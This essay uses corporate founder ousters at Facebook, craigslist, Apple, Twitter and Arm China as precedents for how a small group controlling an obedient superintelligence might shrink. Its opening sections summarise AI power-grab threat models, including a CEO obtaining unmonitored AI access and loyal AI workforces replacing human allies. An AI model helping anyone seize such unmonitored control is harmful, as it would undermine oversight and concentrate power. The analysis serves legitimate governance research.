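# Co-founder ousters and the consolidation of control in technology companies, as precedents for control of superintelligence

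## Who controls a company, and why this matters for superintelligence

Many technology companies begin with a few founders who divide the shares and the work among themselves. This arrangement often changes as some founders leave and colleagues or investors push others out. At a few companies, one founder ends up with enough votes to overrule everyone else. People who worry about advanced AI have reason to study these contests as precedents for how control of superintelligence might be decided.

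Suppose the leaders of an AI company, perhaps five or six people, jointly control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose also that the system does what they ask. Would they keep sharing control, or would the group shrink, perhaps to one person?

No such system exists, and either supposition could be false. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a story of this kind and lists the assumptions it depends on. One is that developers can get an AI system to pursue the goals they intend, though the project thinks this may well be false. Another is that a single company has a commanding lead, since close rivals would make it harder for any one group to act against government and civil society.

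The main reason to expect the group in control to shrink is that its leader may stop needing allies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, observes that even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would end that dependence. A leader who had taken power with human help could then replace all the humans, "including their closest allies". Forethought also expects fewer people inside AI companies to have access to their systems. Companies will restrict which employees can use the systems as they become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Human researchers will no longer need access once AI systems do the research. However, Forethought mostly treats "one or a few people"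 as a single case and leaves open whether a small group would shrink further.

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it took opposite sides on how badly a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would behave. Herd is guardedly optimistic about even a lone ruler. He puts the chance of a truly horrible person gaining control at 1 to 10 per cent for the most likely candidates, though he admits this figure is very uncertain. He still thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer, because averaging the members' wishes would reduce the effect of one very bad member, provided the system was reliable enough that no member could gain from a power struggle. In contrast, cousin_it expects rival rulers to compete, and expects the winners to be those who care least about ordinary people. Herd also fears competition.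 In a longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that people behave worse while they are fighting for power than when they hold it securely.

*The value of moral diversity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another argument for having several rulers rather than one. A sole ruler may be surrounded only by people who depend on him and won't argue with him, whereas people who share power can challenge each other's values. Any such benefit lasts only while power remains shared.

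### Shares, votes, board seats and offices

A founder can hold four different things in a company: shares, votes, a board seat and an executive office. Shares are portions of ownership, with a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Votes let the founder take part in shareholders' decisions, most importantly the election of directors. Each share usually carries one vote, but a company can issue some shares with many votes and others with none. A board seat makes the founder a director, one of the people legally in charge of the company. An executive office, such as chief executive, is the job of running the company day to day.

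Different people can take these away. Many American technology companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules are the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and the bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers hold their posts. In practice the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders normally cannot. A company can give shareholders that power in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 ruling in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw meant to give shareholders the same power. The court thought the bylaw would interfere too much with one of the directors' most important functions.

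Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all of a company's directors, with or without a reason. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* traces this rule through a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. So a board can fire a founder as chief executive but cannot remove him as a director.

The statute has exceptions that a careful founder can use. If directors serve staggered terms, with only some up for election each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If one class of shares has the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove him without cause. Someone with a small part of the shares may therefore hold a board seat that the other shareholders cannot take away without cause. The certificate can also give one director more votes than another.

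A board can dismiss a chief executive who holds a majority of the shareholder votes, and he can then use those votes to try to replace directors. Eldon Klaassen held nearly all the common stock of Allegro Development Corporation, and with it a majority of the votes, when the board replaced him as chief executive. He responded with a written consent, a document that lets shareholders act without a meeting, declaring two directors removed and three seats filled. The directors denied that it had any effect. Klaassen also claimed that he was still chief executive, and the dispute came before a Delaware judge in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013).

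Shares are the hardest of the four to take away. Directors and other shareholders usually cannot confiscate shares that a founder has fully earned, though they may be able to shrink his percentage by issuing new ones. A "controller" is a person or group that can decide shareholder votes and, through them, who sits on the board. A controller does not need to hold any office, because he can replace directors until the board will appoint the officers he wants.

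Fiduciary duty limits how all these people may use their powers. It is the legal obligation of someone who manages affairs on behalf of others to take proper care and put their interests before his own. Directors and officers owe it to the company and its shareholders, and controllers can owe it too. If a controller has the company sell him new shares at a bargain price, which makes everyone else's stake smaller, the other shareholders may sue him for breach of fiduciary duty. Broadly, the Delaware Code protects such a deal from challenge if a committee of directors with no stake in it approved it and had the power to refuse, if a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders who knew the facts approved it, or if it was fair to the company and its shareholders. A founder who loses a vote therefore has some protection against the winners, as long as a court can make them obey.

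### Three events behind the word "ouster"

An ouster is the removal of a founder, against his or her will, from office, the board or a meaningful shareholding. People often use the word much more broadly, without distinguishing between a founder leaving the team, a founder losing office, and control passing to someone else. Consolidation of control is a fall in the number of people whose agreement is needed to decide what the company does.

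Tern Software, an invented company, has 100 shares with one vote each. Ana holds 40, Ben 35 and Chloe 25. All three are directors, and Ben is chief executive. None of them has a majority of the votes, but any two of them together do.

In the first year, Chloe tires of the work and quits her job, but keeps her shares and her board seat. In the second year, Ana and Chloe, who hold two of the three board seats, dismiss Ben as chief executive and hire an outsider. In the third year, Ana buys 15 of Chloe's shares. In the fourth year, Ana sells all her shares to an investor.

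| After this event | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Investor | Fewest holders who make a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe resigns her job | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| The board dismisses Ben | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana buys 15 shares from Chloe | 55 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana sells to the investor | 0 | 35 | 10 | 55 | 1 |

Ben's dismissal is the only ouster in the story, but it doesn't consolidate control, because Ana still needs a second shareholder to get her way. Ana consolidates control a year later through a friendly sale in which nobody loses a job or a seat. The sale doesn't change Ben's holding, but it leaves him in a much worse position. Until then he could hope to win Chloe over and outvote Ana, but now no alliance would be enough. The last sale takes control away from the founders altogether but doesn't concentrate it any further, because a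 single holder already made the decisions.

Statistics on founders who left or lost their jobs are therefore weak evidence about consolidation unless they also record who ended up with the votes. The last column of the table is the most relevant to the question about superintelligence.

### Formal and operational control

Everything so far concerns formal control, which is the legal right to decide. People hold it through votes, board seats or office. Operational control is the practical ability to make a system or organisation act, whoever holds the legal right. A board may dismiss a chief executive and then find that the staff still follow his instructions and that only he has the passwords.

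Something similar happened at Arm China, a joint venture in which the British chip designer Arm held 49 per cent and a consortium led by a Chinese equity fund held the rest. In June 2020 the board voted seven to one to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, according to *Arm's IPO Potentially in Jeopardy Due to Rogue China Unit* (Tom's Hardware). The day after Arm announced the decision, the venture put out a statement that Wu was still in charge (*Arm China defies UK parent to keep CEO*, TechNode, 2020). Wu also kept the company chop, the seal that makes official documents valid in China. *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues* (Che) quotes Arm's complaint that Wu refused to step down or hand over the chop, and that he was spreading fear and confusion among employees. Wu undoubtedly stayed in command, but Arm was a party to the dispute, so its description of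 the mood inside the company deserves some caution.

The stand-off lasted about two years, and The Wire China reported that Arm China could make no major business changes in that time. In April 2022 the board voted again, unanimously, and Arm (2022) announced that the matter was closed. By then the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of the two new chief executives as the venture's legal representative. Less than a week later, the venture complained that Wu was still refusing to hand over his duties, and Ye (2022) noted that some of the staff had opposed his removal. The venture had to declare a single social media account official because Wu and his supporters were using others to attack the board's decision. Even after that, according to The Wire China, Wu owned around 17 per cent of the company through various holding companies and was pursuing legal action.

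Wu kept control because he had the company's seal and people willing to follow him. Staff loyalty can also undo a board's decision, as it did in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days. If a superintelligence did a company's work, operational control would belong to whoever could give it instructions that it followed. That could be the chief executive, a majority of the board, or an engineer with the right credentials, and the certificate of incorporation would not determine which.

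### The claim about precedent, and what counts as a coup

Writers on AI and the seizure of power have mostly used the coup as their model, as the title of Forethought's report suggests. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats AI developers seizing control as a separate path from a military coup, but it focuses on what they might do to the rest of society rather than to one another. This report tests whether contests over control inside companies are a closer precedent than coups for how a small group in command of a superintelligence would treat its own members. If so, anyone trying to forecast whether such a group would shrink should study company founders before studying military juntas.

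The comparison needs a definition of a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies before settling on their own. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the elite inside the state to remove the country's sitting leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A coup attempt need not involve bloodshed, and most do not. The definition excludes plots, rumours, popular uprisings and foreign invasions.

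Forethought uses the term more loosely, to include a head of state who uses AI to escape the limits on his own office. Powell and Thyne exclude such self-coups, as well as lawful changes of leader. In 1962, Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria through a vote of confidence in the assembly, then quickly dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Neither step counts as a coup under their definition, because the first was legal and el-Azm was already the leader when he took the second.

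They also leave out purges that keep the chief executive in office. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu, so the data does not include the episode as a coup. The same rule applies to purges among plotters after they take power. A junta could shrink from seven members to one without adding a coup to Powell and Thyne's list, as long as the last member had been the chief executive throughout.

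## Dilution and vesting, with the Facebook case

Dilution is the fall in a founder's percentage ownership when a company issues new shares to other people. A founder who holds s of the company's N shares owns s/N of it, and s/(N + M) after it issues M new shares to others.

Suppose founders A, B and C hold 5, 3 and 2 million shares, so C owns 20 per cent. Investors then pay $5 million for 2.5 million new shares, and C's stake falls to 2/12.5, or 16 per cent. The company later issues another 8 million shares for free, 5 million to A and 3 million to B. C now owns 2/20.5, or about 9.8 per cent.

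| | At founding | After the investors buy in | After A and B receive 8 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 48.8% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 29.3% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 9.8% |
| Investors | 0% | 20% | 12.2% |

The first share issue dilutes all three founders equally, since each keeps four-fifths of their previous percentage. They lose no money if the investors paid a fair price. At $2 a share, C's 2 million shares were worth $4 million before the deal. Afterwards the company is worth $25 million, including the new cash, and C's 16 per cent is still worth $4 million.

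The second share issue raises no money. C's stake is now worth about $2.4 million, and the $1.6 million C lost has gone to A and B. This is selective dilution, which falls on C because the other founders receive the new shares. The investors lose value too, and investors often protect themselves by negotiating a preemptive right, which lets them buy enough of any new issue to keep their percentage.

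Selective dilution doesn't necessarily change who can outvote whom. Whether it consolidates control depends on how the recipients divide the new shares. If each share carries one vote, A could make a majority with any one of the other holders before the second issue, and the others could outvote A only by all voting together. Both are still true afterwards, although C has lost nearly two-fifths of her stake. But if A had taken 6 million of the new shares and left B only 2 million, A would own 53.7 per cent and would need nobody's agreement, even though C's loss would be the same.

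In a Delaware company, the board can issue shares up to a limit set in the certificate of incorporation, and shareholders must vote to raise that limit. To issue new shares, A and B therefore need a majority on the board, and they may also need a majority of the shareholder votes to raise the limit. A founder who can't block either vote has to rely on a contract or a court.

### Vesting

Under a vesting agreement, a founder agrees to earn his shares over time and may lose some of them if he leaves early. A common schedule lasts four years. If the founder leaves in the first year, he earns nothing. He earns a quarter of the shares on the first anniversary and a forty-eighth of the total each month after that. When he leaves, the company can buy back the shares he hasn't earned, typically at the price he paid, which may be a fraction of a cent per share.

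A founder who leaves after 18 months has earned 18/48 of his shares, or 37.5 per cent. If C had left then, after the investors bought in but before the second issue, she would have kept 750,000 shares and the company could have bought back the other 1.25 million. The buyback would have reduced the total to 11.25 million shares, of which C would have owned 6.7 per cent. That is less than she held after the selective dilution in the example above, and her colleagues would not have needed to issue any new shares.

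Founders agree to vesting so that a colleague can't quit after a few months and keep a fifth of the company. But vesting also gives them a reason to dismiss a colleague before his shares vest. The company can buy back the same number of shares whether he resigns or his co-founders force him out, unless his contract has an acceleration clause, which vests some or all of his shares at once if the company dismisses him. After the four years, the company has no unvested shares left to repurchase, and colleagues who want to shrink his stake must buy him out or dilute him.

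### Eduardo Saverin at Facebook

The best-known victim of selective dilution is Eduardo Saverin, one of the founders of Facebook. In 2003 Mark Zuckerberg, then in his second year at Harvard, asked Saverin to put up $15,000 for servers for his new website. Saverin was to get about 30 per cent of the business in return, according to Mashable (2011). *How Mark Zuckerberg Booted His Co-Founder Out Of The Company* (Carlson, 2012) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on leaked messages and unnamed sources.

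In April 2004 the two students and a third, Dustin Moskovitz, formed a limited liability company in Florida. Zuckerberg owned 65 per cent, Saverin 30 and Moskovitz 5. That summer Zuckerberg and Moskovitz moved to California to work on the site, while Saverin took an internship at a bank in New York. Zuckerberg had asked Saverin to set up the company, find funding and devise a business model, and complained that Saverin had done none of these. He was also angry that Saverin had run free advertisements on the site for his own jobs website.

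Investors wanted to put money in, but the founders first had to re-form the business as a Delaware corporation, and Saverin was slow to sign. Zuckerberg owned nearly two-thirds of the company but still needed Saverin's agreement. He told a confidant that he would form a new company, have it buy the old one, and give Saverin a smaller share of the new one. "After this I have control," he wrote. He expected Saverin to sue and was prepared to settle.

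The new corporation was formed on 29 July 2004 and acquired the Florida company. On 27 September the investor Peter Thiel took 9 per cent for $500,000. Carlson puts the founders' stakes after this deal at 40 per cent for Zuckerberg, 24 for Saverin and 16 for Moskovitz, with about 20 per cent set aside for future employees. With Thiel's 9 per cent, these figures add up to more than 100, so at least one is wrong. If the founders' figures are roughly right, though, this round did not single Saverin out, because his percentage fell by a fifth while Zuckerberg's fell by nearly two-fifths.

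On 31 October Saverin signed a shareholder agreement that gave him 3 million shares in the new company. In the same agreement he handed over his intellectual property to the company and his voting rights to Zuckerberg, who became the sole director.

The selective dilution came on 7 January 2005, when Zuckerberg had the company issue 9 million new shares. He took 3.3 million himself and gave 2 million each to Moskovitz and Sean Parker, a co-founder of the music service Napster who had joined the previous summer. Carlson doesn't account for the other 1.7 million. Saverin received none, and his stake fell from about 24 per cent to below 10, according to Carlson.

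The formula gives a different answer. If 3 million shares were 24 per cent of the company, it had 12.5 million in all. Issuing another 9 million would make 21.5 million, leaving Saverin with about 14 per cent. Pushing him below 10 per cent would have taken more than 17.5 million new shares. Carlson may have missed another issue, or one of his figures may be wrong. Saverin evidently lost around half of his percentage. On the same assumptions, Zuckerberg took just about enough new shares to keep his percentage level, and the gains went to Moskovitz and Parker.

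The most damaging document is an email from Zuckerberg to his lawyer, which Gizmodo reprinted without a date. Zuckerberg thought it safe to ask Saverin's permission to issue shares, but less wise to tell him who was getting them. He asked whether they could issue them without making it "painfully apparent" to Saverin that his stake was falling to 10 per cent. He also set a price of half a cent per share, with the company paying its insiders bonuses to cover the cost and the tax. If that was the price in January, the whole issue cost $45,000. Thiel had paid more than ten times as much for 9 per cent of the company a few months earlier.

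The lawyer replied that the grants would dilute only Saverin's stake, and warned of a substantial risk that Saverin would claim a breach of fiduciary duty.

Saverin apparently discovered what had happened only in April 2005, when the company wrote asking him to approve another funding round. His lawyers answered fifteen days later, and Zuckerberg fired him the next day.

Zuckerberg seems to have gained control before the January share issue. If Carlson's dates are right, Zuckerberg had been the sole director since October and already had Saverin's votes. Springmeyer, a start-up lawyer, argues in *Founder Dilution* that the main purpose of reducing Saverin's ownership was not to strip him of monetary value. The messages from the summer support this, since Zuckerberg mostly complained in them about delays and about needing Saverin's consent. The argument explains the January issue less convincingly,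 because that issue took a good deal of value from Saverin after he had signed away his vote. By the time Facebook filed to go public in 2012, Zuckerberg's power rested on other arrangements, as the Benton Foundation's *Zuckerberg Remains the Undisputed Boss at Facebook* (2012) noted.

### The lawsuits, the book and the film

Facebook and Saverin sued each other, and the accounts differ on who claimed what. Carlson reports that Facebook sued first, arguing that the agreements of October 2004 were invalid, and that Saverin then accused Zuckerberg of spending company money on himself. Compass Lexecon's *Facebook Founders Litigation* reports instead that Saverin challenged the agreement, asking a California court to declare it void because Facebook had induced him to sign it by fraud. He also asked the court to declare that he had a right to 30 per cent of the company, protected from any future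 dilution. Both accounts could be true of different stages of the dispute, but Saverin had the more obvious motive to escape the agreement, since he had lost his votes through it.

The second claim was ambitious, because to hold one founder at 30 per cent, a company must give him three new shares for every seven it issues to anyone else, which dilutes all the other shareholders. Compass Lexecon, a firm of economic experts working for Facebook, studied how often founders of comparable companies had such a right. It reports that the case settled in mediation for "a small fraction of the amount claimed", though the firm has reason to make the sum sound small when describing its own client's success.

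The settlement left Saverin with a stake that Carlson valued at more than $4 billion just before Facebook went public in May 2012. Gizmodo put it at around $5 billion, out of an expected $100 billion for the whole company. These estimates imply a holding of 4 or 5 per cent, but later funding rounds had diluted everyone's shares, so they don't show what percentage he won in the settlement. Facebook also began to list him as a co-founder, in 2009 according to Mashable, and he stopped talking to the press.

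Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether the share issue was lawful or on who had deceived whom. The best evidence is the leaked messages and emails, but whoever leaked them chose which ones to pass on. Zuckerberg, Saverin and Facebook declined to be interviewed by Carlson.

The popular version comes from Ben Mezrich's book *The Accidental Billionaires* and the 2010 film *The Social Network*, which drew on it. Saverin had approached Mezrich during the dispute, so the book originated in one side's grievance. Carlson calls the film a work of fiction and thinks it makes Saverin more of a victim than he was. The film is poor evidence for what anyone said or intended, but the dates, the share numbers and the lawyer's warning don't depend on it.

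### How a court treated selective dilution at craigslist

In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled on a case of selective dilution in which the victim was a large company, eBay, rather than a founder. Craig Newmark had started craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, and ran it with its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster. In 2004 eBay, an auction company, bought out the third shareholder, which left Newmark with 42.6 per cent of the shares, Buckmaster with 29 and eBay with 28.4.

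Neither Newmark nor Buckmaster had a majority, but they had signed an agreement to vote each other onto the three-person board. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, Chandler (2010) therefore treated the pair as a single controller with fiduciary duties to eBay.

eBay held the third board seat because craigslist used cumulative voting. Each share carried three votes, one per seat, and a shareholder could give all of its votes to one candidate. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares, so for every 100 shares in the company it had 28.4 × 3 = 85.2 votes. The other two shareholders had 214.8. If they split these evenly among three candidates, each candidate would get only 71.6. Any shareholder with more than a quarter of the shares could guarantee itself one of the three seats.

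By contract, eBay could also veto new share issues and changes to the certificate of incorporation, and it had a preemptive right. It would lose these protections if it competed with craigslist in online job advertisements, which it did in June 2007 by launching a rival site in the United States. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, but it refused. He and Newmark spent the next six months planning with lawyers, adopted three measures at the start of January 2008, and told eBay only afterwards.

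Under one measure, craigslist offered every shareholder one new share for every five on which the shareholder granted it a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match any outside offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined. The company issued the two men about 14.3 new shares for every 100 already outstanding, which cut eBay's stake from 28.4 to 24.9 per cent. That stake was no longer large enough to guarantee eBay a board seat. The evidence suggested that the two men had chosen the one-for-five ratio for this reason.

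They also adopted a poison pill, a plan meant to deter people from buying shares. If someone's holding passes a set limit, the other shareholders can buy new shares for almost nothing, which dilutes that person's stake. The limit was an extra 0.01 per cent for eBay and 15 per cent for a newcomer, so eBay could neither add to its stake nor sell it as a single block. Finally, they staggered the board, so that only one seat came up for election each year. Cumulative voting doesn't help a minority shareholder in an election for one seat, so eBay would have lost its place on the board even without the dilution.

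Chandler cancelled the share issue. Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and profited from it as shareholders, so they had to prove that it was entirely fair, both in its price and in how they had dealt with eBay. Approval by independent directors or shareholders might have helped them, but they were the only sitting directors and eBay was the only other shareholder.

The two men argued that they had offered everyone the same terms, but Chandler found that those terms burdened eBay more. Each man already held a right of first refusal over the other's shares, so granting one to craigslist changed little for them. eBay could sell its shares freely, and accepting would have made them less attractive to buyers. If it refused, its stake would shrink. Either way, the two men would benefit. The controllers still owed eBay fiduciary duties even though it had lost its contractual veto.

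Chandler also cancelled the poison pill. Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service from whoever might own it after their deaths. Chandler concluded they had really wanted to punish eBay for competing. He added that directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a policy of not trying to make shareholders richer.

The judge left the staggered board in place. Delaware law gives a minority shareholder no right to a board seat, and eBay had given up its power to block the change when it chose to compete. The company also had a rational business reason to keep a competitor out of meetings where directors discussed confidential plans. Judges presume that directors acted properly when they gain no personal financial benefit from a decision, and eBay had failed to show bad faith.

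*Ebay Gores Craigslist* (McIntyre, 2010) relays eBay's public statement from the day of the ruling, in which eBay stressed that the court had restored its 28.4 per cent stake. However, eBay had not recovered its guaranteed board seat. Chandler also declined to make the two men pay eBay's legal costs, because they had taken advice and sincerely believed their measures were lawful.

### What a diluted founder can recover

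A court that finds selective dilution unlawful can cancel the new shares or award money. Cancelling the shares is simplest when the insiders still hold all of them, as they did at craigslist. It becomes harder once outsiders have bought into the company, and a settlement in cash or shares may then be more practical. Most of these disputes are about the value the victim lost, which judges and mediators can estimate.

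Influence is much harder to recover. Even if a judge had cancelled Facebook's January 2005 share issue, Saverin would have returned to about 24 per cent against Zuckerberg's 40, and Zuckerberg would still have controlled his votes. To regain a say, Saverin also had to overturn the October agreement, which may be why he challenged it. None of the accounts of the settlement mentions a board seat or a job for him.

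Delay also favours the people in control. The craigslist ruling came more than two years after eBay sued, and Saverin's dispute lasted about four years. By the time it ended, Facebook was far larger, and Zuckerberg had been running it throughout.

The craigslist case suggests that a founder who wants to keep influence should secure it by contract before any dispute, with a veto over new shares, a preemptive right or a guaranteed board seat. Chandler relied on fiduciary duty to protect the size of eBay's stake after its contractual rights had gone, but he would not use that duty to give eBay a permanent seat it had failed to negotiate. Either protection could fail if the majority controlled a superintelligence and could ignore the court.

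## Removal by the board at Apple, Twitter and Uber

A founder whose shares are safe from dilution can still lose his job, because the directors decide who runs the company. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors must normally be present for the board to act, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of five, removing the founder usually takes three votes, but two are enough if only three directors attend.

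### Who chooses the directors

Investors in a young company often negotiate for board seats when they buy shares. They and the founders then sign a voting agreement, in which they promise to vote for one another's nominees. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025) is a template from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body. In its examples, a named investor picks one director while it keeps a minimum holding, and the founders who still work at the company pick another. The chief executive has a seat while in the job. The other directors jointly choose a "mutual" director, who has no tie to the company or its investors.

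A voting agreement binds even a shareholder with a majority of the votes. Hodgson Russ explains that the majority shareholder in the Gorman case resorted to a bylaw because his voting agreement kept him from electing most of the board.

As a company raises money, its investors tend to gain a larger share of board seats. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017 (venture capital is money from funds that invest in young private companies). At the first funding round, the average board had 3.6 members, and executives held a majority of seats at 47 per cent of the companies. After the second round, the median company had two executives, two investors and one independent director on its board. By the fourth, investors held a majority at 62 per cent of companies.

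Dilution explains only part of this shift, which persists when Ewens and Malenko account for changes in ownership. They suggest that a company depends less on its founder once it has a product to sell. Bargaining power also matters. Investors had a board majority after the second funding round at 60 per cent of companies that first raised money in 2003, but at only about 25 per cent of those that did so in 2013, when capital was more plentiful.

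These figures probably understate how much founders lose. Ewens and Malenko count every executive director on the entrepreneurs' side, even a hired chief executive who replaced a founder. Their sample also has relatively few companies from California, where Apple, Twitter and Uber were founded.

### A board of five

Suppose a company has a typical five-member board after its second funding round. Dana and Eli are the founders, and Eli is chief executive. Fay and Gus represent investors, and Hana is independent. Any three directors make a majority, and there are ten possible trios.

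| Majority of three | Number of trios | Trios without Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Both founders and one investor | 2 | 0 |
| Both founders and Hana | 1 | 0 |
| Both investors and Hana | 1 | 1 |
| Both investors and one founder | 2 | 1 |
| One founder, one investor and Hana | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

When the two founders vote together and the two investors do too, neither pair has a majority, so Hana settles every disagreement between them and her one vote has as much power as either pair's two.

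If the investors want to dismiss Eli, who will vote against it, they need Hana's vote as long as Dana supports him. If Dana turns against him, any three of the other four directors can dismiss him. The investors can then do it with Dana's vote and without Hana's, or Dana and Hana can do it with one investor's vote. Eli's best protection is therefore his co-founder's support, and the independent director's vote is decisive mainly while the founders stay united. The same count holds for any five people who decide by majority, including five who jointly instruct an AI system.

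Dismissing Eli can also change who sits on the board, because under the NVCA template the shareholders must vote a former chief executive off it and elect his successor. In one version of the template, a founder who stops working for the company also loses his say over the founders' seat. If the board hires an outsider to replace Eli, Dana becomes the only founder among the five directors, which can strengthen the investors. If Dana takes the job herself, she gets the chief executive's seat, and if she is the only founder still working there, she can also choose who fills her old one. She would then hold or control two votes instead of one.

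The value of an independent director depends on her staying impartial. Broughman argues in *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (2010) that an unbiased third person with the casting vote can stop either side from exploiting the other. Ewens and Malenko found some support for this. When a company's first investors included one with a record of replacing chief executives, an independent director was 19 per cent more likely to hold the casting vote. But Malenko notes in a separate summary that independent directors who join later tend to have closer ties to venture capitalists. Hana's position is also insecure. Under the template, all the other directors must agree on whom to appoint, but a majority can have her removed.

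### Steve Jobs at Apple

Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded Apple in 1976, and in 1983 Jobs recruited John Sculley from Pepsi-Cola to be chief executive. By early 1985 Jobs was chairman of the board, the largest shareholder with 11.3 per cent, and head of the division that made the Macintosh. He reported to Sculley as a division head while chairing the board that Sculley answered to. *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985) gives a detailed account of what followed, based on anonymous insiders.

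The Macintosh missed its Christmas sales target by about 50,000 machines, and sales fell further in the new year. Jobs and Sculley blamed each other. On 11 April the board, whose members included the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, resolved that Jobs should give up the Macintosh division, but it set no date. Sculley took this as the start of a gradual handover, while Jobs seems to have taken it as a reprieve.

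In May, Jobs decided that the board would have to choose between him and Sculley, and began to sound out directors and executives. One director told him that the board supported Sculley. On 23 May, Jobs's aides urged him to fight and proposed winning the directors over one by one. Sculley found out almost immediately and confronted Jobs in front of the other senior executives the next morning. On 27 May, Jobs gave a dinner for Mike Markkula, a director and former Apple president who owned 9 per cent of the shares, but Markkula said little. Sculley telephoned Jobs the following night and told him that he would have no part in running the company. Apple announced its reorganisation on 31 May.

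Jobs's shares were not enough to prevent his removal. Even with Markkula's support, he would have had only about a fifth of Apple's shares on his side, and he needed a majority of the directors immediately.

Jobs stayed on as chairman with almost nothing to do. In September he disclosed plans for a new computer company and recruited five Apple employees to join it. Tech Insider's *Apple Chairman Jobs Resigns, Citing Firm's 'Hostile' Response to New Venture* reports that an unnamed director accused him of trying to deceive the board, which Jobs denied. He resigned on 17 September according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Split at Apple Comes to Light*, or a day earlier according to Poynter (2014). He still owned about 5.5 million of Apple's 61.8 million shares, or 9 per cent, which Sculley said was not enough for a successful takeover.

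The accounts disagree about who pushed for the removal. According to Uttal, the directors had been urging a reluctant Sculley to assert himself since December. Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* reports that Sculley threatened to resign at the April meeting unless the board took the Macintosh division away from Jobs. Mac History's *Showdown at Apple* likewise quotes him telling the directors to back him or find a new chief executive. Both versions could be true if Sculley gave his ultimatum in response to the board's urging.

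Later writers also disagree over whether Jobs quit or the board fired him. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) describes Jobs quitting as soon as the board sided with Sculley. The reports from 1985 show that he lost his operating job against his will in May, then resigned as chairman in September.

John Sculley gained from Steve Jobs's removal at Apple and remained chief executive until June 1993, according to the Computer History Museum (2012). No other founder gained from it, because Steve Wozniak had already left in February 1985.

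Jobs returned because Apple bought his new company, NeXT, for $400 million in December 1996. Apple was struggling under its chief executive, Gil Amelio. When Amelio left, Jobs offered to help find a successor and then took the job himself, as Cult of Mac recounts. Apple announced him as interim chief executive on 16 September 1997. Jobs, whom the board had once stripped of executive power, now held it over the whole company. In 1985 he had run only one division, under a chief executive he could not remove. He regained power through a sale and a vacancy, without having to win a contest for shareholders' votes.

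### The founders of Twitter

Twitter began inside Odeo, a company run by Evan Williams. Jack Dorsey, an engineer there, had the idea for short status messages and built a prototype with Biz Stone. Noah Glass was another co-founder. Many accounts of how the founders fell out rely on Nick Bilton's book *Hatching Twitter*. Bilton said in a Digiday interview, *NYT's Nick Bilton*, that they fought over power and influence, not money.

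Glass was the first to go. According to Fortune's *6 things we learned from 'Hatching Twitter'* (2013), the book accuses Dorsey of secretly working to get Glass fired and then blaming Williams for it. The Next Web (2013) reported that Dorsey denied issuing any ultimatum about Glass. The accounts conflict, but in both the dispute was among the founders, and Dorsey later ran Twitter as chief executive.

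Dorsey lost that job in October 2008. *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey steps down* (Roizen, 2008) reported the official version, that he made way for Williams. *'Hatching Twitter' review* (Newton, 2013) says that Williams and the board forced him out. The directors had given Dorsey three months to improve matters, but after about a month two of them, Fred Wilson and Bijan Sabet, who both represented investors, dismissed him at a hotel breakfast. One founder had joined with the investors against the other, which was the threat Eli faced in the example above. Williams became chief executive, and Dorsey kept a board seat without a vote.

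Williams held the post for about two years, until Dick Costolo, the chief operating officer, replaced him in the autumn of 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *'Hatching Twitter' is a Silicon Valley drama of feuding founders* (2013) describes Dorsey's comeback as a boardroom coup against Williams. It also criticizes weak anecdotes in the book, and Dorsey contested parts of the book, so his exact role is uncertain.

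The change of power at Twitter is better documented. Hempel (2011), in *Biz Stone departs, Trouble@Twitter continues*, reports that Dorsey was back by March 2011 as head of product, while also running Square, his payments company. Williams gave up his daily work at Twitter the day after Dorsey announced his return. He remained a director and the largest shareholder, with an estimated 30 to 35 per cent. That was about three times Jobs's stake at Apple, but neither stake protected its holder's job.

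Dorsey regained influence at Twitter in 2011, but Costolo, a hired manager, was chief executive. Dorsey later succeeded him and ran Twitter and Square at the same time, according to Vanity Fair.

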